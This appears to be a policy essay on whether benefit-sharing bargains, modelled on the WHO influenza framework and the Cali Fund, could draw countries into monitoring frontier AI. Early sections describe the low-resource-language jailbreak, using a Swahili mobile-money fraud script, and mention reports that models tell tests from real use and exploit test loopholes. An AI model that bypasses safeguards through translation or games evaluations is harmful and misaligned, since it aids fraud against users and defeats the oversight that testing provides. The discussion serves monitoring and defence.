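# Benefit-sharing bargains for participation in frontier AI risk monitoring

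## What frontier AI monitoring needs and what a bargain would trade

In a benefit-sharing bargain for AI risk monitoring, a country or organisation helps to watch how the most capable AI models behave in return for something of value, such as money, training or access to the models. The idea comes from biodiversity and health law. Under the World Health Organization's 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, for instance, countries share influenza virus samples and receive vaccines, money and laboratory support in return. Nobody has yet built a full scheme for AI. Whether one could work depends first on what the monitoring requires and who holds it.

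### Who makes the models and who sees them fail

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting letters, while older systems did a single job. The boundary is loose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. The boundary also moves, because a frontier model becomes an ordinary one as more capable models are released.

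Developers are the companies that train frontier models, and deployers are the organisations that put models to use, such as banks, hospitals and ministries. Developers are few and geographically concentrated. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Users are spread across the world, and more than a billion people now talk to an AI system each week.

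How much a developer can see after releasing a model depends on how it was released. Many models run only on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can study requests, tighten a filter or close an account. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the model without the developer seeing how they use it. They can also retrain their copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

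Monitoring is meant to detect problems early enough for someone to act. These problems include safeguards that fail, harm that has already begun, and undiscovered dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Testing before release catches some of them. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Laboratories also can't test a model in every language, payment system and hospital ward. Some monitoring therefore has to happen after release, among real users. Bengio and colleagues call the study of these real-world uses and their effects "ecosystem monitoring".

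Speed matters because of what the same scientists call the evidence dilemma. A government may entrench useless rules if it regulates before it has enough evidence, but may let serious harm occur if it waits for proof. Better monitoring shortens the wait for evidence, although it does not remove the dilemma.

Some governments have set up AI safety institutes for this purpose. These are public bodies that test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes their usual tasks as evaluating the capabilities and risks of AI systems, conducting safety research, and sharing the results. Even these institutes have limited information. The United Nations panel found that government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share.

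### A safeguard that fails in one language

Suppose a fraudster in Kenya asks a chatbot for a phone script that will persuade people to reveal their mobile-money PINs. The chatbot refuses when asked in English but writes the script when asked in Swahili.

The victims notice the theft first, then the mobile-money company's fraud desk, then perhaps the police. They may not realise that an AI system wrote the words. The developer could fix the fault by retraining the model or adding a filter that works in Swahili, but it is probably in California and it does not know about the theft. It has the conversation on its servers, but its automated checks may be as weak in Swahili as the safeguard was. If the model is open-weight, the developer does not have the conversation and can fix only the next version.

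Swahili speakers in Tanzania, Uganda and Congo face the same danger as those in Kenya. So do people who speak no Swahili, because a criminal anywhere can translate a forbidden request into a language in which the safeguard is weak and translate the answer back. Earlier research, which *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) summarises, established that this trick worked. The Kenyan fraud desk thus holds information that would protect many strangers, but its only incentive to collect that information and send it abroad is to reduce its own losses.

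The example resembles one the United Nations panel uses, an East African scam built on mobile money and local languages. Citing studies from 2024 and 2025, the panel states that models produce unsafe answers more readily in "low-resource" languages, those with little machine-readable text for training. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test by several AI safety institutes that supports this. When testers used prompts meant to bypass the safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Swahili, and also in Japanese and Korean, which are widely used. In Swahili, the two models tested differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories of harm, so the weakness depended on the model as much as on the language.

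Newer and larger experiments are evidence against the general claim. *ROK-FORTRESS* tested 13 models released in 2025 and 2026 on MultiJail, an established set of harmful requests in ten languages, collecting 81,900 request-answer pairs. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages had shrunk to within one per cent. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also uses MultiJail, and covers 61 model configurations and 1.9 million responses. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. Native speakers also confirmed that severe mistranslations in the test material accounted for some of the most extreme results.

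These results deserve weight, but both rest on the same public list of requests, and developers can train against a public list. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would handle requests that aren't on the list, such as one involving an overlooked mobile-money scam. Scoring errors can also make a model look safer than it is. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, found many more answers that were both unsafe and badly written than in English, and it warns that garbled output can pass for a refusal.

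On balance, the language of a request no longer predicts very well whether a leading developer's safeguards will fail. This weakens the claim that frontier models are generally unsafe outside English, but it weakens the case for local observers much less. If failures do not follow a simple rule, they have to be found one at a time by people who can read the answers and know how local scams work.

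### Three things a contributor could supply

A contributor is the country or organisation that supplies monitoring material or work. It has three main things to offer.

Incident data are records of harm or near misses involving an AI system. In the Kenyan case, this is the fraud desk's file, which contains the script, any clues about which model wrote it, the dates, and the sums lost. A near miss would be a customer hearing the same script but hanging up before losing money.

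Evaluation participation means supplying testers, test material, language skills or legal access for tests of a model's abilities and safeguards. For example, Swahili speakers might write the kind of requests a local fraudster would make and then judge the model's replies. A realistic test may also need legal access to real complaint records, or permission to probe a system that a public agency is running. Only someone with authority under local law can grant either.

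Deployment telemetry consists of logs and statistics on how a model is used and behaves after release. A bank that runs an AI assistant could count how often the assistant refuses a request and how often staff overrule it, and check whether either figure jumps after an update. Telemetry is the most continuous source of evidence, but it is awkward to share because, as the United Nations panel notes, there is still no common standard for analysing usage patterns while protecting privacy.

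An incident record arrives after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, while an evaluation can take place before a model is on sale. Telemetry may reveal a slow change that no single user would think to report. Only whoever runs the system can supply it, and for an open-weight model that is the deployer, who may hold the only logs.

### Where access and benefit-sharing comes from

Access and benefit-sharing (ABS) is an arrangement in which users of a resource give its supplier agreed benefits in return for access. It entered international law with the Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Until then, collectors had commonly treated wild plants, seeds and microbes as free to take. A company could carry a plant out of a tropical country, develop a drug from it and owe that country nothing. The Convention recognised each state's authority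 over the genetic resources in its territory and required users to obtain the state's informed consent, on terms both sides had agreed, before taking material.

When genetic material leaves one country and the profit arises in another, the first country's courts have no reach there. The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty adopted in 2010 and in force since 2014, therefore obliges the countries where laboratories and companies work to check that users obtained their material lawfully. The benefits can be payments, such as royalties, or joint research, training or technology.

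All of this assumes that the supplier can refuse. A state that controls access to a forest has something to trade, but it is much less clear that a ministry can withhold knowledge of an AI failure, because a journalist or a foreign researcher may discover the failure independently.

In AI policy, "benefit sharing" usually has a broader meaning. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, uses it for efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits by sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems or the profits. Most of the motives the paper describes, such as economic development and technological self-determination, do not require the recipient to do anything in exchange. In the exception, a leading AI state might make access to benefits conditional on adopting common governance frameworks, to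 draw other countries into safety standards. Here, a benefit-sharing bargain is a narrower version of that proposal, in which the condition is taking part in monitoring AI risk.

### How a bargain differs from aid, duty and purchase

The quickest way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens when the contributor stops contributing.

Unconditional aid may be worthwhile, but it does not depend on the recipient contributing to monitoring. If a developer gives Kenyan universities free use of its model, researchers there may well test the Swahili safeguards, but they keep their access even if they never run a test. Under a bargain, that access would shrink or end. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a country without trained testers cannot contribute until somebody has trained them, so the first benefits provided under a bargain can look exactly like aid.

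A legal duty penalizes a party that stops reporting, rather than rewarding it for reporting. The leading example is European Union law, which will require companies that place high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues note that signatories to an accompanying voluntary code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. Legal duties have the advantage that nobody has to be persuaded, but they apply only where the legislature has authority. The EU cannot order a Kenyan payments company to open its fraud files, and the code binds developers, who in the example did not know about the theft.

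In an ordinary purchase, a developer might pay a firm in Nairobi for 5,000 Swahili test requests. Once the firm has delivered and the developer has paid, neither owes the other anything. The developer can stop ordering and may keep the results to itself. A purchase can be cheaper and faster than a treaty, and it is probably better when the developer needs a known quantity of known material. It works badly for events that no one can specify in advance. A bargain would commit a contributor to keep watching and to share what it finds, and commit the other side to keep delivering benefits, before either knows where the important failure will turn up.

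### How few countries can monitor AI now

Few countries take part in frontier AI monitoring so far. Governments founded the main network of AI safety institutes in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, lists ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Even counting every EU state, the network covers only 35 countries. Kenya is the only African member. China is not a member, although Chinese and American companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Some governments may test models outside the network, so the membership list may not include every government that does this work.

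The members' joint testing has also been sparse. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint exercises that the network had published by November 2026. They are from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and the United States did not take part in the last.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. It found that 128 showed some form of commitment to responsible AI, but only 25 had monitoring and evaluation reports or platforms, and only 29 had independent oversight bodies. These figures cover all AI policy, including hiring software and facial recognition, so the number of governments able to monitor a frontier model must be lower. The United Nations panel similarly concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models,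 and that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. If fraud desks in Nairobi, Dar es Salaam and Kinshasa all suspect that an AI system wrote the same script, only the Nairobi desk has a national member of the testing network to turn to.

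## The influenza sample framework and what it has delivered

For about fifty years, national laboratories around the world sent flu samples to a few specialist centres that worked with the World Health Organization (WHO). The centres used the samples to track new strains and to prepare the viruses that companies use to make vaccines. No treaty obliged countries to take part, and they received no set reward. In December 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had begun to infect people. That refusal led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, a benefit-sharing agreement that is the nearest thing to a working model for a bargain over AI monitoring.

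### What Indonesia objected to and what it won

Indonesia had cooperated at first. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces its change of position to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia supplied. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. As Indonesia saw it, poor countries were giving away viruses and could not afford the vaccines that companies in rich countries made from them. The US National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) reports that when Indonesia asked for vaccine, the WHO replied that it had no process for supplying countries directly.

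Indonesia claimed the samples as its sovereign property, borrowing the principle from the Convention on Biological Diversity. Fidler finds this plausible insofar as no treaty then in force required a country to hand over flu samples. He thinks the appeal to biodiversity law is much weaker, because that law rewards countries for conserving living things, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and the aim was to eradicate it. The United States argued that new international health regulations, due to take effect in June 2007, obliged every country to share viruses without preconditions. But the regulations require countries to report "public health information" and do not expressly mention sharing samples, so lawyers could interpret them either way.

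Indonesia had leverage whether or not it was right about the law, because bird flu had hit the country hard and global surveillance depended on its strains. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, US$18 million towards vaccine factories and a stockpile, but the stand-off continued.

On 23 May 2007 the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the WHO's member states, passed a resolution recognising states' sovereign right over their biological resources. It asked the WHO to set up a vaccine stockpile, find ways to distribute pandemic vaccine fairly at affordable prices, and draft standard terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia had therefore won a negotiation that spring, but no guarantee of vaccine. It resumed some sharing in September 2007 (Garrett and Fidler, 2007, *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*),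 but the underlying dispute took almost four more years to settle.

### Who got vaccine in 2009

A different flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009 while the talks were still going on. Countries with cases shared their samples and asked for nothing in return. Rich countries then bought almost all the vaccine that manufacturers could produce, according to Fidler's *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (2010).

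Even rich countries worried about losing access to vaccine. Canada gave its contract to a Canadian company because it feared that other governments would restrict exports. Australia told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet Australian needs before shipping vaccine to the United States. The United States promised on 17 September to donate 10% of its purchases, but production problems followed, and on 28 October it said that at-risk Americans would come first. Rich governments had agreed to donate only after learning that the virus was mild and that a single dose would protect an adult, which doubled the supply.

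All this supported Indonesia's complaint but weakened the bargaining position of the countries that shared it, because rich countries had obtained both the virus and the vaccine without conceding anything. Fidler saw no path to a global agreement, but governments reached one the following year. He also predicted that rich countries would value their freedom of action even more in a severe pandemic than in a mild one, which fits the "vaccine nationalism" that the National Academies describe during COVID-19.

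### How the PIP Framework works

The World Health Assembly adopted the PIP Framework unanimously in May 2011. It covers H5N1 and other influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal flu or other diseases. The framework is a non-binding resolution. Its force comes from two standard contracts that are legally binding.

Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA1) sets the terms on which laboratories in the WHO's network share these viruses with one another. The network had 152 laboratories at the time of the WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017), which reports an independent group's 2016 assessment of the framework. Of these laboratories, 143 were national influenza centres in 113 countries.

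Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2) is a contract between the WHO and anyone outside the network who receives a virus. The recipient chooses its obligations from a list that varies by type of organisation.

| Recipient | Obligation | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs | Choose at least two | Donate at least 10% of pandemic vaccine production; reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices; donate antivirals; reserve antivirals at affordable prices; license technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms; license it free of royalties |
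| Makers of other pandemic products, such as diagnostic kits | Choose one | Donate kits; reserve kits at affordable prices; strengthen laboratories in developing countries; transfer technology; grant either kind of licence |
| Everyone else, including universities | Consider contributing | Any of a list of similar measures |

The vaccine options apply to "real time" production, so the WHO receives its share as vaccine leaves the factory, not after richer buyers have been supplied. Under the WHO's model contract, negotiators can agree on a share from 5% to 20%. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026) report in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* that many vaccine makers have agreed to donate 8% and reserve another 2% at affordable prices.

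Licences would let factories in developing countries make the products themselves, but companies have avoided them. In the 14 contracts with manufacturers that Rizk, Strobeyko and colleagues (2022) reported on in *What Are the Options?*, every company had chosen to supply products. The companies may have got their way because the WHO is a weak negotiator. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* notes doubts that the WHO has had the bargaining power governments expected when they made it the go-between.

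Companies that make flu vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests and use the network also owe a yearly cash "partnership contribution" totalling US$28 million, which originally equalled half the network's running costs. Under the WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025), the money goes to preparing for a pandemic, responding to one, and running the framework's secretariat. The WHO's Executive Board allotted 70% to preparedness and 30% to response, according to a WHO guide. Preparedness covers laboratories and surveillance, studies of how much illness flu causes, drug regulation, public communication, and plans for deploying vaccine.

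### One sample from Hanoi to a vaccine factory

If a poultry farmer in northern Vietnam falls ill and the national influenza centre in Hanoi finds a new H5N1 strain, the centre must send the network a sample in a timely manner and "as feasible". It doesn't have to pay for shipping, because the companies' contributions have covered the WHO's entire shipping fund since 2015. It should also record the shipment in an online tracking system, so that Vietnam can see where its virus goes.

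The parcel goes to one of six WHO collaborating centres, such as the one in London. The scientists there must report their findings to the network and put the virus's gene sequences in a public database within three months of finishing them. They may also turn the strain into a candidate vaccine virus, a weakened version that grows well in eggs and still provokes the right immune response. They must share that widely too.

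A vaccine company that requests the virus takes on obligations to the WHO. It must sign a contract called an SMTA2, and it may not pass the virus to anyone who has not signed an agreement with the WHO. Negotiating these contracts sometimes delayed urgent shipments, so the WHO now allows a virus to be shipped before the contract is signed, under a "shipment notice". A company that will not accept the obligations must cancel its request. The contracts generally leave the company free to patent what it develops, so Indonesia did not get what it wanted on patents.

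In an ordinary year, the company owes only its share of the cash contribution. If the strain causes a pandemic and the company chose the usual package, it must give the WHO 8% of its vaccine for free and sell it a further 2% at an affordable price. The WHO distributes the donated doses to countries according to need.

The company never owes Vietnam anything, because only the WHO and the recipient are parties to an SMTA2. Neither the contract nor distribution by need ties a country's share of vaccine to the samples it has sent. The advantage of this pooling is that nobody has to negotiate the price of a virus during an emergency, but it also means that a country has little to lose by sending fewer samples. Companies have a clear exchange, in which they provide products and money and receive a virus, while countries share samples mainly in the hope that the common pool will serve them when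 they need it.

### Fifteen years of results

The WHO's 2026 summary, *15 years of PIP implementation*, reports more than 100 signed SMTA2 contracts, securing about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. The contracts also cover up to five million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

The number of contracts overstates what the WHO has secured. PreventionWeb's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm*, a WHO text from February 2026, reports that the WHO signed eight new agreements in 2025 and that only 19 contracts were with manufacturers of pandemic products. Most of the others must therefore be with universities and similar recipients, which may only have to promise to consider contributing.

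The 19 contracts nonetheless cover more than 900 million doses of vaccine, up from about 350 million at the time of the 2016 review. If that is 11% of production, the WHO expects the world's factories to make about eight billion doses. Its share would be enough to vaccinate about one in nine people on Earth, or one in eighteen if each person needs two doses. These figures are forecasts, because the contracts promise a percentage of production and the number of doses will depend on how much the factories make.

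Companies have paid in about US$350 million since the first payments arrived in 2012. That equals twelve and a half years of the full contribution, so most of the money due has come in. The 2016 review found that the WHO had collected 96% of the sums due for 2013 and 2014, although some companies paid late. The WHO has spent the preparedness money in 86 countries. The head of Egypt's drug regulator credits the WHO's support with helping the agency become the first in Africa to reach a high WHO rating for regulating both vaccines and medicines. This testimonial comes from the WHO's anniversary page, so it may not be representative, but it describes a benefit that arrived without a pandemic.

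The record on virus sharing is worse. Sharing rose after the framework began and peaked at 370 viruses in the year to July 2013. In the year to July 2015, the tracking system recorded 156 shipments from the specialist centres, 71% fewer than the year before. In the following year it recorded 84 viruses shared by the collaborating centres. These figures count different stages of sharing, and national centres often failed to log their shipments, so they don't form a consistent series. Comparing them with the years before 2011 is even harder, because countries then had no system for tracking where their viruses went. But missing records don't fully explain the fall. The framework's advisory group found that between 2011 and 2016 some countries shared far fewer viruses than they had confirmed human cases.

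The trouble may have continued. Members of the WHO's Executive Board were still asking for reports on sharing trends, and for remedies for any disruptions, in the 2022 discussions that PHM's *Item 16.1 Influenza preparedness* records. (PHM is the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists.)

### How much of this did the framework cause?

No country stayed outside the framework, so nobody can compare sharing with and without it. The National Academies conclude that the process encouraged sharing in the years after 2011. The timing is consistent with this, but a new strain, H7N9, also emerged in 2013, and laboratories responded promptly. They would have had more viruses to send that year under any rules.

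Recorded sample sharing later fell while companies were paying their contributions and signing contracts, which counts against the idea that bigger benefits bring in more samples. The 2016 review lists several possible reasons. Some laboratories thought that sending a gene sequence made the sample unnecessary. Others read "as feasible" differently, or had to get export papers from several ministries. The review also lists worries about losing sovereign control, but most of the reasons are administrative, and a larger share of vaccine would not remove them.

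Sharing also had less room to improve than Indonesia's case suggests. Countries shared H1N1 freely in 2009, and Fidler observed in 2010 that Indonesia was still the only country to have refused to share. The network processes more than 12 million samples a year, most of them presumably seasonal flu, which earns no benefits under the framework. Scientists and health ministries evidently have other reasons to take part, such as wanting a vaccine that matches the strain in their own country. The framework's main effect may have been to prevent another country from refusing as Indonesia did, which would not show up in the statistics.

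It is much easier to show that the framework caused the benefits. In 2009 the WHO had to appeal for donations, and manufacturers initially offered theirs without a delivery date. Now it has signed contracts for a share of production, and companies pay a yearly sum because the framework calls for it. For a similar AI scheme, this is good evidence that companies will sign contracts and pay when they need what a network supplies, but weak evidence that contributors will supply more as a result.

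### Vaccine promises that no flu pandemic has tested

The contracts require delivery of the vaccine only in an influenza pandemic, and there has not been one since 2011. COVID-19 did not trigger them because it is a coronavirus disease. So far the doses are only promised, and *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes them as a virtual stockpile.

The promises could fail in two obvious ways. A company might escape its obligation through a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. The WHO's model contract leaves the clause's wording to the parties. Morich and colleagues cite an analysis by the legal scholar Rourke that found broad, confidential clauses, some of which list pandemic influenza itself as such an event. A company with that clause might be excused during the kind of emergency the WHO wanted the vaccine for. A government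 could also block exports, since the contract binds only the manufacturer. To guard against this, the 2016 review group asked vaccine-producing states to commit to releasing the WHO's doses in real time.

Defenders reply that the framework is useful before any pandemic begins. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) calls it the only functioning global access and benefit-sharing system for public health. Farida Al Hosani, head of the Global Institute for Disease Elimination, says on the WHO's anniversary page that it "doesn't wait for the pandemic to unlock its resources". This is a good argument for the cash contributions, because better laboratories are useful whether or not the vaccine ever arrives.

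It doesn't settle the question of the vaccine, where the defenders' better argument is the comparison with 2009. The usual 10% package is about the size of the donation the United States promised that September and then postponed. A contract gives the WHO a claim on vaccine from the first batch onwards, and companies agreed to it before they knew how scarce vaccine would be. Even if several companies or governments defaulted, the WHO would probably start from a stronger position than it did in 2009.

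### Seasonal strains and sequence data

The same laboratories handle seasonal and pandemic flu, but the framework covers only pandemic flu. National centres therefore rarely use its procedures, and the 2016 review attributes many of the gaps in the tracking system to this. According to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, a manufacturer that wants to use a seasonal virus commercially may have to agree terms with the virus's country of origin under the Nagoya Protocol, which could delay the choice of strains for the yearly vaccine.

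The framework's defenders can fairly answer that the Nagoya Protocol creates this problem and the framework avoids it. Rizk and colleagues note that the European Union, for instance, recognises the framework as a specialised system consistent with the protocol. The protocol exempts such systems from its country-by-country terms. This is a reason to bring seasonal strains into the framework, but doing so would attach benefit claims to a very large number of samples that are already shared without them. The 2016 review group recommended a study before any change.

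Sequence data are a more serious problem because the framework's definition of "biological materials" covers physical viruses but not their genetic sequences. The collaborating centre in the Hanoi example must publish the sequences, and companies can increasingly design vaccines from them. Downloading a sequence without receiving the virus does not oblige a company to sign an SMTA2. The 2016 review group warned that this gap could make the framework irrelevant and proposed adding sequences to the definition.

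In the framework's defence, a sequence could not fully replace a sample when the group reported, mostly because regulators required physical virus for product development. The yearly contribution also depends on using the network, so a company can owe money without receiving a particular virus. In 2019 the World Health Assembly closed part of the gap with an amendment, included in the second edition of the WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*. The amendment requires companies that use the materials only indirectly to sign an SMTA2 in certain circumstances, but it still depends on a physical virus. Governments have yet to agree on rules for the PABS annex, the part of the 2025 Pandemic Agreement meant to cover both samples and sequences, as Shao (2026) notes in *Beyond frictionless access*.

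## When a shared resource can be traded, and when it cannot

The PIP Framework's gap on genetic sequences matters for AI monitoring because incident records and usage logs, like sequences, are files that any recipient can copy. Attempts to trade genetic sequences are therefore a closer parallel to an AI bargain than the trade in samples, and so far they have gone badly.

### Five conditions for a bargain

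No treaty sets out when a bargain of this kind can work. The test below is a working one, drawn from the influenza case and the disputes that followed it. A shared resource can be traded for benefits if:

1. the contributor controls it and can keep others from using it (economists call this excludability);
2. users have no good substitute for it;
3. somebody can trace who uses it and for what;
4. the other side can deliver the benefit it promises; and
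5. the delay that bargaining causes costs less than the bargain gains.

A physical virus sample does reasonably well on all five. Only a limited number of secure laboratories hold live H5N1, and a government can stop shipments, as Indonesia did. Indonesia's strains were also hard to replace, because vaccine makers need a virus that closely matches the one infecting people. A sample is hard to replace only while the virus is rare. Once H1N1 had spread around the world in 2009, dozens of laboratories could have supplied a sample, so one country's refusal would have made little difference.

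The WHO can trace a virus sample fairly easily if laboratories log their shipments, because each parcel has a sender, a courier and a recipient. A recipient can grow more virus and pass it on, but that takes a suitable laboratory, and the contract limits who may receive the virus. The benefit is less certain to arrive, because the promises to supply vaccine remain untested.

Under the condition about delay, a bargain is worth making only when *G* > *c* × *d*, where *G* is the value of the material it brings in that would not have come otherwise, *d* is the number of days spent negotiating, and *c* is the harm done by each day of delay. In a quiet year *c* is close to zero, so even a dispute as long as Indonesia's may do little harm. In the first weeks of an outbreak *c* can be very large. If cases double every four days, one case becomes eight during a twelve-day negotiation. On this reasoning,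 it makes sense for the WHO to let laboratories ship a virus before the company signs, and to settle the terms years ahead, when a day of argument does almost no harm.

### Why a genetic sequence is harder to trade

A virus's genetic sequence is a string of letters short enough to email, about 13,500 for influenza and 30,000 for the virus that causes COVID-19. A laboratory can withhold a sequence, but after publishing it, the laboratory has no practical way to stop anyone from using it.

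Users also have substitutes. If one country withholds the sequence of a spreading virus, a hospital elsewhere can get the same sequence, or a very similar one, from an infected traveller. For some purposes the sequence can replace the sample, which weakens the bargain over samples too. After Chinese scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of a vaccine within days, without a sample. Companies still need live virus, however, to test whether a vaccine works.

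Tracing is difficult even when a company wants to be honest. Its scientists may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries and end up with a product that matches none of them. In December 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity accepted that tracking all "digital sequence information", the convention's term for such genetic data, was impractical.

A vaccine factory can set aside doses in exchange for a file as easily as for a virus sample. Delay matters more for the file, though, because it could have arrived in seconds. A few days of paperwork may go unnoticed when shipping live virus, which already needs permits and cold storage.

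Sequences may still have some bargaining value, because a database can keep some control over data without driving contributors away. GISAID, a database that many flu and COVID-19 laboratories use, admits only registered users who accept its terms, yet laboratories have uploaded millions of sequences to it. But those terms mainly require users to credit the laboratories and try to work with them, which is a much smaller concession for a company than giving up a share of its vaccine.

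### What the Cali Fund has collected

After giving up on tracing, governments tried a general contribution from the industries that use genetic data. They created the Cali Fund in 2024 at COP16, the convention's conference in Cali, Colombia. They adopted the decision early on 2 November, after last-minute amendments from India. *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* (Ramakrishnan, 2024) says these amendments helped developing countries keep their sovereign rights over genetic resources.

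The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Larger drug, cosmetics, biotechnology and breeding companies are meant to pay it 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, regardless of which genetic sequences they have used. According to Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading*, the payments would apply to companies that meet at least two of three proposed thresholds, which are $20 million in assets, $50 million in turnover and $5 million in average profits. At least half the money is for the needs of Indigenous communities in developing countries.

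This resembles a tax, but payment is voluntary. Drafts of the decision used words such as "shall", but the final text says only that companies "should" contribute, as Dwyer (2025) reports in *Revealed*. Many African and Latin American governments had wanted a binding duty. An analysis the convention requested in 2024 put the possible income at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

By 20 October 2026, twenty months after it opened, the fund had collected $7,085, or about $7 for every $1 million in the lowest estimate for a single year. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) lists all three payers: Prozomix and TierraViva AI, both British, gave $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM gave $1,085. Two others had pledged $3,571. When the convention's next conference closed in Yerevan on 31 October, Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) still described the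 fund as nearly empty.

If these three companies paid at the suggested rates, all the money so far has come from businesses too small to be asked to contribute. At those rates, a payment of $5,000 implies a turnover of $5 million or a profit of $500,000, each a tenth of the threshold.

The large companies know about the fund. Emails Dwyer obtained show that British officials invited AstraZeneca and GSK, the country's two biggest drug companies, to be among the first contributors. AstraZeneca was still assessing its position and declined a meeting, while GSK said it was waiting for clarification. Dwyer estimates that the suggested rates would have cost AstraZeneca $54–88 million a year and GSK $41–46 million.

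### Why companies have not paid

In the same Straits Times article, Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, gives the simplest explanation, which is that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. According to Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet, no country has a law that rewards contributions, and none is discussing one.

The industry blames non-payment on the fund's design. Its international drug association says the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use genetic data to discover medicines. Companies also want to know how the money will be spent, and want each country to accept the fund's receipts so that they don't pay twice. These reasonable worries could explain why a company pays late or argues for a lower rate, but they explain almost complete non-payment less convincingly. The British drug association told the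 government that companies must stay free to decide whether to pay at all, which suggests that better accounting would not be enough.

Flu companies, by contrast, have paid the WHO most of the money due under the PIP Framework, which is also non-binding. They are a small group that sells largely to governments, so they may be easier to embarrass. But they also depend on a laboratory network for viruses. Companies that use sequences from an open database have no such dependence, because they get the same data whether or not they pay into the Cali Fund.

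GSK's preferred alternative would restore some of that dependence. In August 2024 the company suggested to British officials that organisations using open sequence databases could pay a subscription, tiered by size. Database operators could then in principle deny access to those that had not paid. But the databases would have to stop being fully open, which many scientists would consider too great a loss.

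A compulsory levy would not require restricting access to the data. In a report for the British government, a consultancy estimated that a 1% levy on the profits of large British companies that depend on sequence data would raise nearly £64 million ($85 million) a year. It predicted that every payment method it compared would do some harm to innovation, and that a levy on profits would do the least.

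The fund is young, and Landry thinks it cannot be judged by the sum collected alone. A group of supportive governments, the Friends of the Cali Fund (2026), drafted a joint statement in June promising to promote it. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor quoted by Dwyer, thought investors would reward the first company to contribute, but no large company has contributed since. Unless governments make payment compulsory or give contributors something that others cannot have, there is little reason to expect the next two years to be very different.

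### The plant treaty and the Nagoya Protocol

The 2001 International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the plant treaty) went further towards requiring payment. Its members put seeds of 64 crops and groups of forage plants into a common pool, and anyone who takes seeds signs a standard contract. A company that breeds a new variety from them and stops others from using it for research and breeding owes a little under 0.8% of sales of that variety. If the company leaves the variety open to other breeders, payment is voluntary.

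Seeds are physical objects supplied under a signed contract, so they are much easier to control and trace than genetic sequences. Payments were still slow to arrive. The treaty's members aimed to raise US$116 million for the benefit-sharing fund by the end of 2014, but the first payment based on a company's seed sales came only in 2018 and was about US$119,000. Governments, not seed companies, have supplied most of the fund's income.

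Breeding a variety can take ten years, which explains some of the wait. But companies could also avoid owing anything by breeding from their own collections or from seeds outside the pool, or by protecting a variety under plant breeders' rights, which normally leave others free to breed from it. Users with good substitutes can thus defeat a bargain even when the contributor controls the resource and the contract is clear.

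The treaty looks more successful when judged by its non-monetary benefits. A country that puts its seeds into the pool can draw on everyone else's without waiting for a company to make a profit. This benefit does not depend on sales forecasts, and members can check whether they are receiving it.

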